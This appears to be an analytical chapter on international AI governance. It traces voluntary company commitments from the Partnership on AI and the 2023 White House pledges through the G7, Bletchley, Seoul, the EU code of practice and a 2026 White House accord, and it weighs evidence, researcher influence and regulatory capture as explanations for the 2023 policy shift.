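Treaties bind the states that join them and reach companies only indirectly. If a treaty required developers to test frontier models, each member state would have to put that duty into its own law before any company had to obey it. A company in a state that stayed out would have no such duty. The wording of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* reflects this division. States "must" respect international human rights law, while private companies "should" act in line with frameworks such as the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises.

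Businesses can have a formal place in an international body. Employers' delegates have voted alongside governments and trade unions in the International Labour Organization since 1919. Among the AI proposals made before 2023, Erdélyi and Goldsmith's came closest to this arrangement, since some of their organisation's members would have come from industry. Castel and Castel would have required companies to apply for licences. Even in 2023, Trager and colleagues gave companies a mainly advisory role.

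By then governments had begun to deal with AI companies directly. Since 2023 companies have signed commitments, reported on how they follow an international code, agreed to let governments test their models, and attended summits with heads of government.

### Self-regulation before ChatGPT

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study and publish good practice. Charities and universities joined later. The partnership could bring rival companies together, but it had no power over their products and made no promises to governments.

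In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that private firms do much of the regulating. A government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheap and effective methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

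Clark and Hadfield used the example of commercial drones, which an attacker might confuse by deliberately altering their inputs. One regulator might require a second sensor on every drone, while another might test each new model by attacking it before approving it. If several governments licensed the same regulator, a drone maker could satisfy all of them by following one set of rules, and the governments would not need a treaty.

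Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on the government's ability to measure outcomes. This is feasible for drone accidents, which are frequent, but much harder for catastrophes, because a private regulator with poor methods could go years without one occurring.

In June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT was released, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs jointly published *Best Practices for Deploying Language Models*. The companies, which all sold access to language models, advised developers to publish rules for users, enforce them through measures such as content filtering, and document their models' known weaknesses. Companies were therefore already agreeing, though only among themselves, on common rules for large language models.

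### From the White House to the G7

The table lists the main arrangements since then.

| Arrangement | Companies | Main promise | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test new leading models, protect their weights and report on them | No penalty in the text |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | At least 13 pledged in 2025 to report on how they follow it | Manage risks throughout development and use | The OECD can remove the company from a public list |
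| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | Nine, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one | Nothing specific | – |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework and keep risks below the company's own limits | No penalty in the text |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Most leading Western developers, but not Meta | Give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria | The Commission can fine companies that break the AI Act |
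| White House accord, September 2026 | Six | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Not legally enforceable |

The seven companies that went to the White House in July 2023 were all American and made their promises to their own government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies would have insiders and outsiders try to misuse new models, share information about dangers, protect unreleased weights from theft, and reward people who reported flaws. They would also help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study harms to society, and develop AI to help with problems such as climate change. The commitments would last until regulation covered the same issues.

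The Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. American law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a regulator could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deception, but this would be an indirect way to enforce the commitments.

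The commitments were also narrow. Those about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any already released. A company releasing a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 would not have had to test it or publish a report. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model, which closed most of this gap.

One of the voluntary commitments was to set up or join a forum for sharing safety practices. Four of the seven companies launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House meeting, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports, partly to help its members keep their commitments. It can spread good practice but is badly placed to punish a member.

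The G7 code followed in October 2023 as international guidance. Some of its text came almost directly from the White House commitments, which seven American companies had accepted in July. Both documents mention models that copy themselves, and both add that hacking abilities "could also have useful defensive applications". Several passages of the code state that organisations "commit" to something, although governments issued it and no company had signed it. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* praised the code for extending the White House commitments beyond the United States.

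The code's eleven actions go further than the White House list in some places, for example by covering copyright, personal data and the risk that one failure sets off a chain reaction across a city. But the code is voluntary guidance, and each country may apply it in its own way.

For more than a year nobody monitored how companies used the code. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework. The Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that promised to take part, seven of them Japanese. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that a company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They don't assess whether the answers are true, though the OECD may remove a company from the list if it later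 emerges that the company didn't act as it had reported.

The OECD released a shorter version in May 2026, mainly to attract small and medium-sized companies. *Unmitigated?* (2026) objects that the OECD still does not ask companies which risks they face or which safeguards address each one. A company could therefore describe its committees and procedures at length without naming any risks.

### Bletchley and Seoul

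At Bletchley, company leaders took part in a session with leaders from ten countries and the European Union. A UK government press release announced that countries and companies had agreed a "ground-breaking plan" for safety testing. The statement from the session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much weaker. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, and governments planned to invest in their own testers. *Safety Testing* states that developers have a responsibility to test their models, but it contains no explicit promise to let a government test a model before release.

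According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had separately promised the British government before the summit that they would give its institute access to their latest models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements with the American institute in memoranda they signed in 2024, and GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that three more companies joined them in 2026.

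The Seoul commitments of May 2024 committed companies to more than any earlier text had. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached it. If no safeguard could keep the risk below that level, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

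However, the commitments let each company set its own limits. Suppose one company will not release a model that gives a novice any significant help with a biological weapon, and another withholds one only if it could design a new pathogen unaided. Both have kept the commitment to set a limit, but the second could sell a model that the first would not release. The commitments recommend consulting governments on the limits "as appropriate", which leaves the companies free to ignore the advice.

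A company can also join an international arrangement when its government does not, as happened in Seoul. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China did not sign the governments' declaration there, while the Chinese company Zhipu signed the companies' commitments. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined later. A treaty could not have covered them without China's consent. But according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), none of the three had published a framework by November 2025, and neither had five of the other 17 signatories.

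Google did publish a framework, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without details of the model's safety tests. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking another part of the commitments, its promise to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). According to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, a summary of an article in TIME, Google gave the British institute access to the model only after its release. The lawmakers sought redress through an open letter, and the Seoul text gave them no stronger means.

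### Voluntary frameworks in binding law

The EU and California have since attached legal consequences to frameworks like those promised in Seoul. A developer can sign the EU's code of practice to show that it complies with the AI Act, and it then has to give the AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses is still bound by the act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

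California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The strictest rules start at $500 million in annual revenue, and even for a company of that size the maximum fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The law also encourages vague promises, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to pause training when a model passes a particular test. The EU's approach handles this better because the criteria for the framework come from outside the company.

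### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and stop it from hacking into other systems.
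2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign it, although both companies had signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments.

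The accord is more practical than the 2023 commitments about who inside a company should notice a failure, but much less specific about what counts as one. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, its text states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time. The outside auditor resembles the private regulators that Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019, but in their scheme a government licensed the regulators and could dismiss them. Under the accord, the company brings in the auditor and may be reluctant to choose a strict one.

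Two of the signatories had already gone further. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to admitting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators who work inside a company could watch a training run in progress, which an auditor who visits once a year cannot do. But they would be there only with the company's permission, so a government could not rely on their presence as it can on that of an inspector with a legal right of entry.

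### How companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments on what they had made public by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limited access to its model weights to staff who needed it. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the team discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half, so the wording of the commitments evidently left a good deal to interpretation.

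The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. This does not show that membership raised their scores. The first companies to sign the commitments also scored higher than later ones, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the commitments may have changed little.

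All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. High scores can also mislead, since fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although half of the 16 made no models that produced either.

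Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company could do better or worse in practice.

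Anthropic had scored 80 percent in the study of the White House commitments. The two results are compatible, because Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for meeting a minimum reading of their own promises, while Stelling and colleagues compared them with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. Inexperience explains only part of the shortfall, since a company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. It may still be unfair to expect a young industry to match a nuclear power station.

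The Seoul commitments specified that it should be possible to tell whether a company had passed its own limits. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often described these limits with words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, often without naming who could order one. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and most described no senior executive in charge of risk. If the signatories kept to it, the 2026 accord would fill the gap in internal audit but do less about the vague limits.

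### Arguments for and against direct participation

It makes sense to involve developers because they know more about their models than anyone else, and only they can stop a training run or keep the weights off the internet. They can also act quickly. The White House commitments applied at once, while the EU took about five years to get from a draft AI Act to enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and follow one approach across countries with different laws.

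Governments can use companies' knowledge without letting the companies set their own obligations. Aircraft makers know more about their aeroplanes than regulators do, but they still need permission to sell them. Developers who help write the rules may favour rules that suit them, and critics made the same complaint about the agenda of the Bletchley summit.

Competition can weaken voluntary commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that once one laboratory lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow, and that companies can revise their commitments without anyone else's agreement. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead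 over a competitor. A promise to pause would matter most when competitors are close, though Anthropic's position is understandable, since a careful company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a careless one. The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so it would be hard to prove that Anthropic had breached them.

A binding rule for all the leading developers would remove much of this pressure, so companies that want to be careful have a reason to support one. The commitments were supposed to last only until regulation replaced them. Voluntary arrangements are most useful as a trial of rules that governments later make compulsory. They do harm if governments delay regulation because companies have signed them.

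Countries without a leading developer gain the least when companies participate directly. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold sensitive information from the public and share it with trusted bodies, including their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. A Kenyan regulator has no comparable claim to information about an American model that Kenyans use, and may not even know what the company has promised in the United States. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the leading American companies met officials at the White House in August 2026 about a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, and that the administration kept the text private.

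Whether a company keeps its promise to a foreign government also depends on the company's own government, as Britain found when the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers. A treaty between the two countries would have given Britain stronger grounds to object.

On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). The meeting gave governments without an AI institute or leading developer a rare chance to hear from both men directly. But briefing the council places no obligations on the speakers, and the council addresses its binding decisions to states.

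## Why these ideas became policy in 2023

Between July and November 2023, governments adopted versions of most of the ideas that earlier international proposals had lacked. Researchers had published some of these ideas years before, so the timing can't be explained by the ideas being new. Officials may have responded to new evidence from large language models, or to the sudden public attention to AI after ChatGPT and GPT-4. They could also draw on a small group of researchers who had been working on such policies since at least 2018, and both companies and states had something to gain.

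| Idea | Earliest known version for AI | First international proposal | First official adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies as participants | 2018, Erdélyi and Goldsmith | 2018, Erdélyi and Goldsmith | July 2023, White House commitments |
| Guarding against misuse of general-purpose models | 2019, OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 | July 2023, Ho and colleagues | July 2023, White House commitments |
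| A standing government body to measure AI | 2021, Whittlestone and Clark; Stix | 2021, Stix (for Europe only) | November 2023, British institute |
| Rules based on training compute | 2021, monitoring of large users; March 2023, limits on training | March 2023, Shavit | October 2023, US executive order |
| Testing general-purpose models for catastrophic abilities | March 2023, report on the GPT-4 tests | May 2023, OpenAI's founders | July 2023, White House commitments |
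| Frontier AI defined by danger | July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* | August 2023, Trager and colleagues | September 2023, British taskforce |

The first three ideas in the table, and the monitoring of large users of compute, were in print before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 therefore cannot have inspired them, though it may have led a government to adopt them. Shavit's scheme for verifying limits on training appeared in the same month as GPT-4, but its title refers to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. Only the last two ideas are recent enough for GPT-4 to have shaped them.

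The time between publication and adoption varied widely. About five years passed before a government gave companies the sort of role that Erdélyi and Goldsmith had suggested, but Britain adopted the danger definition of frontier AI after only about two months. Yet all six adoptions fell within the same five months, so something that happened in 2023 probably affected all of them, whatever the merits of each idea. But the six are not independent, since three come from a single White House document.

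Some of the dates in the second column may also be too late. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, estimates that it covers at most 70 percent of the relevant research, partly because much of the field's work is unpublished. If an idea first appeared earlier than the table shows, it is even less likely that the release of GPT-4 prompted it.

### New evidence or new attention

Evidence about what language models could do may not fully explain why governments acted in 2023 rather than after GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-4 was much more capable, which gave officials better reasons to worry, but the evidence that it was dangerous was still weak. Its testers found that it failed at most of the dangerous tasks they tried.

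British policy changed faster than this evidence did. In March 2023 the government's white paper on AI mentioned existential risk only briefly, as a serious but unlikely danger. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In June he announced the summit later held at Bletchley. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as panicking. Hundreds of scientists and technology executives had just signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and lawmakers were only beginning to consider how to respond to chatbots. *From Turing to Tomorrow* also says ChatGPT increased concern that Britain's light regulation was inadequate.

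Policymakers in 2023 seem to have responded more to attention than to test results. But an official who cannot judge a technical paper may reasonably treat the signatures of hundreds of experts as evidence, so it is hard to separate the influence of attention from that of evidence.

Later events distinguish better between the possible explanations. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone contrasts Bletchley with the Paris summit of February 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Leading models had become more capable since Bletchley, so officials who were following the evidence should have become more interested in safety. Whittlestone's possible reasons for the decline in interest include new governments, other priorities and a stronger sense of competition.

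Olson (2026) reported in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that the same American administration had dropped its light-touch approach to AI and was considering standards. Anthropic's Mythos, the model in the headline, was much better evidence of danger than GPT-4 had been. Strong enough evidence can apparently move a reluctant government, though the order Trump signed in June 2026 still ruled out licences.

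### Researchers with proposals ready

Several people who worked on the two main papers of July 2023 had been writing for years about how to govern AI or other powerful technologies.

| Researcher | Subject of work before 2023 | Paper by Ho and colleagues | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Main affiliation in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | Malicious use; checking developers' claims | Yes | Yes | OpenAI |
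| Shahar Avin | Malicious use; checking developers' claims | No | Yes | University of Cambridge |
| Allan Dafoe | Malicious use; international control of nuclear technology | Yes | No | Google DeepMind |
| Gillian Hadfield | Licensed private regulators | Yes | Yes | University of Toronto; also worked for OpenAI |
| Jess Whittlestone | Government monitoring of AI | No | Yes | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
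| Robert Trager | Risky technology races, with Dafoe | Yes | Yes | Centre for the Governance of AI |

Some of these researchers had direct access to British officials. Whittlestone spent much of her time before the summit advising officials on the technical side of AI policy, according to TIME. In August, she and Avin co-wrote *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a guide for British policymakers, with three others. The best documentary evidence of influence is that the British taskforce's definition of frontier AI in September matched the wording of a July blog post by Trager and two other researchers.

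Political scientists call a network of recognised experts with a claim to policy-relevant knowledge an *epistemic community*. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) takes from earlier research five conditions that help such a community influence policy:

- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
- The experts understand decision-makers and can reach them.
- The policy field is coherent.
- The experts try to influence an early or technical stage of policy.
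- They are credible, and more united and certain than their competitors.

The researchers had spent years developing their contacts and proposals before ChatGPT made AI far more prominent. If that prominence helped turn the proposals into policy, the same people with the same proposals would have had less influence in 2021. The fate of the government monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark proposed that year is consistent with this. Public attention therefore explains the timing of the policies better than the researchers' work does, though the researchers help explain which policies governments chose.

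Ahmed and others (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good), the long-term future and existential risk had formed such a community around AI safety. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and found members in companies, universities and policy organisations. The community received a large amount of money in 2022 from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and survived the collapse of his company.

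A close network can spread mistakes as quickly as good ideas. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and others found heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that members would all come to think alike. An official who heard the same advice from a company, a university and a think tank might have thought it came from three independent sources when it came from one network.

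Shared membership does not prove that anyone coordinated the advice, though. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* quotes Nevo, a researcher at the think tank RAND, as saying that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met some of them. He also objected to a Politico article that he thought implied RAND was acting improperly by advising policymakers, which it has done for decades.

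The form of the proposals may also have helped. Participants in a workshop described in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) attributed the AI safety community's success partly to tests with numerical results and to practical measures that governments could add to existing rules. A compute threshold is numerical and can be added to existing rules. But numbers do not guarantee lasting influence. NIST's facial recognition tests had also quantified bias, and the British institute still dropped the subject.

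### Who employed the authors

Five of the 11 people who wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues had company affiliations. Three worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and Hadfield listed work for OpenAI as an independent contractor.

*Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, eight of whom listed an AI company or its research laboratory as their affiliation: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI. A ninth, Shavit, contributed as an OpenAI contractor, and two others worked at a law firm. AI companies had a larger share of the leading roles, with three of the six people named first, who set the paper's direction, listing one, compared with five of the other 18.

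Five people worked on both papers, and all except Trager had company affiliations. This does not show that their employers dictated the proposals. *Frontier AI Regulation* states that authorship does not imply an organisation's endorsement, and it argues that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough. But a company could influence proposals without dictating them, by hiring and supporting people whose views already suit it.

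### The case for regulatory capture

In October 2023 the campaign group The Citizens argued in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* that large technology companies and effective altruists had together put distant catastrophes on the Bletchley agenda in place of present harms. It thought the companies stood to gain from this shift in attention. According to Making Science Public, Stilgoe similarly complained that the government had let the industry set the agenda.

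*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Industry influence is therefore not always capture, because regulators need some of what companies know, and a company may support a rule that is also good for everybody else.

Industry lobbied heavily on AI in 2023. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of people lobbying on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85 percent of the 2023 lobbyists. In the same year, 77 percent of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held on AI were with industry. But companies also hire lobbyists when they expect regulation, so the increase may have been as much a result of the new political interest as a cause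 of it.

Wei and colleagues also conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of them, experts named agenda-setting as an important form of industry influence, which supports Stilgoe's complaint. Companies could steer discussion towards some risks and away from others, or publish their own safety practices in the hope that governments would treat them as the standard. One expert compared debating technical details with a company to debating strategy with an army that has all the statistics. Even so, most of those interviewed did not think industry had captured American AI policy.

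In the classic theory of capture, established companies want strict rules because new competitors cannot afford to follow them. Only three of the experts discussed effects on competition. One thought that AI developers were not seeking such protection because their products had not yet succeeded commercially, and another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The experts worried much more that companies would get weak rules or none.

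Later research found a similar pattern. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of capture. The argument that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. The count shows which kinds of influence journalists and others reported, but not how much each one changed policy.

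If companies were mostly resisting regulation, their influence poorly explains why governments adopted new ideas in 2023, though it better explains why so many of the first measures were voluntary. Companies had a reason to cooperate with those measures. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) suggests that the institutes' government status probably helped them get access to models, because a company that refused risked stronger enforcement later.

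OpenAI may also have preferred rules on future models to rules on the ones it was already selling. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites, as an example of regulatory capture, a white paper in which the company urged European regulators to interpret the rules on high-risk general-purpose systems narrowly. The OpenAI founders' proposal for a superintelligence agency, which would not have regulated existing models, is consistent with that preference, but also with a sincere belief that future models would be more dangerous. The two documents cannot show which motive mattered more.

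Defenders of the 2023 proposals can reply that some authors openly discussed regulatory capture. Hadfield and Clark warned in *Regulatory Markets* (April 2023) that regulators can come to depend on industry for information, and that private regulators might help their clients cheat on the government's goals. *Frontier AI Regulation* contains similar warnings. Several of the resulting rules also burden the largest companies most, through high compute thresholds and California's revenue test.

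This is a good answer to the claim that the rules were designed to keep out small competitors, but it answers Stilgoe less well. A company can bear most of the burden of a rule and still benefit if the rule diverts attention from its existing products, and warning about regulatory capture does not prevent capture.

### National ambitions

Britain had its own reasons to make AI safety a priority. *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out that it lacks the United States' influence over AI companies, the EU's market power and China's economic weight. But it could lead in testing models with a few hundred million pounds or less.

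Tony Blair and William Hague, two former party leaders, argued in the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* in June 2023 that Britain could lead in safe AI with regulation that went further than existing proposals but was more attractive to companies and talented people. They wanted the Foundation Model Taskforce to report directly to the prime minister. By the end of the year, Britain had held a summit and set up an institute. The institute later helped lead many of the international network's activities, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025).

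National ambition explains why Britain wanted to lead on something, but it doesn't explain as well why Britain chose catastrophic risk. In April 2023 the government hoped to gain an advantage by building models. A House of Lords committee later complained that the focus on safety had become too narrow and could make the country miss an "AI goldrush" (ITPro, *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*). Public alarm and the researchers' advice probably influenced the choice of subject, and national ambition made that choice easier for ministers to accept.

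### Evidence that could settle the question

Drafts of Biden's executive order would be especially useful because the published version does not explain its compute threshold. If they showed that officials chose 10²⁶ operations by studying which models people had already tested, that would support the explanation that evidence shaped the policy. If they showed that officials copied the figure from *Frontier AI Regulation*, that would establish the paper's influence, but not whether its authors' research or their employers mattered more.

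Records of what officials read and whom they met in the spring of 2023 would help to date the change in their views. If they began to worry before newspapers reported concerns about AI, public pressure would be a less likely cause. Public hearings are a poor substitute for these records because they may not show what persuaded senators in private. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six Senate hearings on AI, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, but such a study can identify only the assumptions that dominated the public discussion.

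Companies' private letters about binding rules would test the claims about their interests. Wei and colleagues report that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private. If a company had privately asked for a licensing system that its smaller rivals could not afford, the classic theory of capture would be more convincing.

Comparisons between countries could help separate the researchers' influence from ChatGPT's. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before either the American order or the British institute. They deal mainly with AI-generated content and the data developers use, and set no compute threshold. This suggests that governments could respond to the new chatbots without adopting this group's ideas, but China's political system differs so much from Britain's that the comparison is weak evidence. A better test would be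 a democracy where ChatGPT was just as popular but few of these researchers had any contact with the government.
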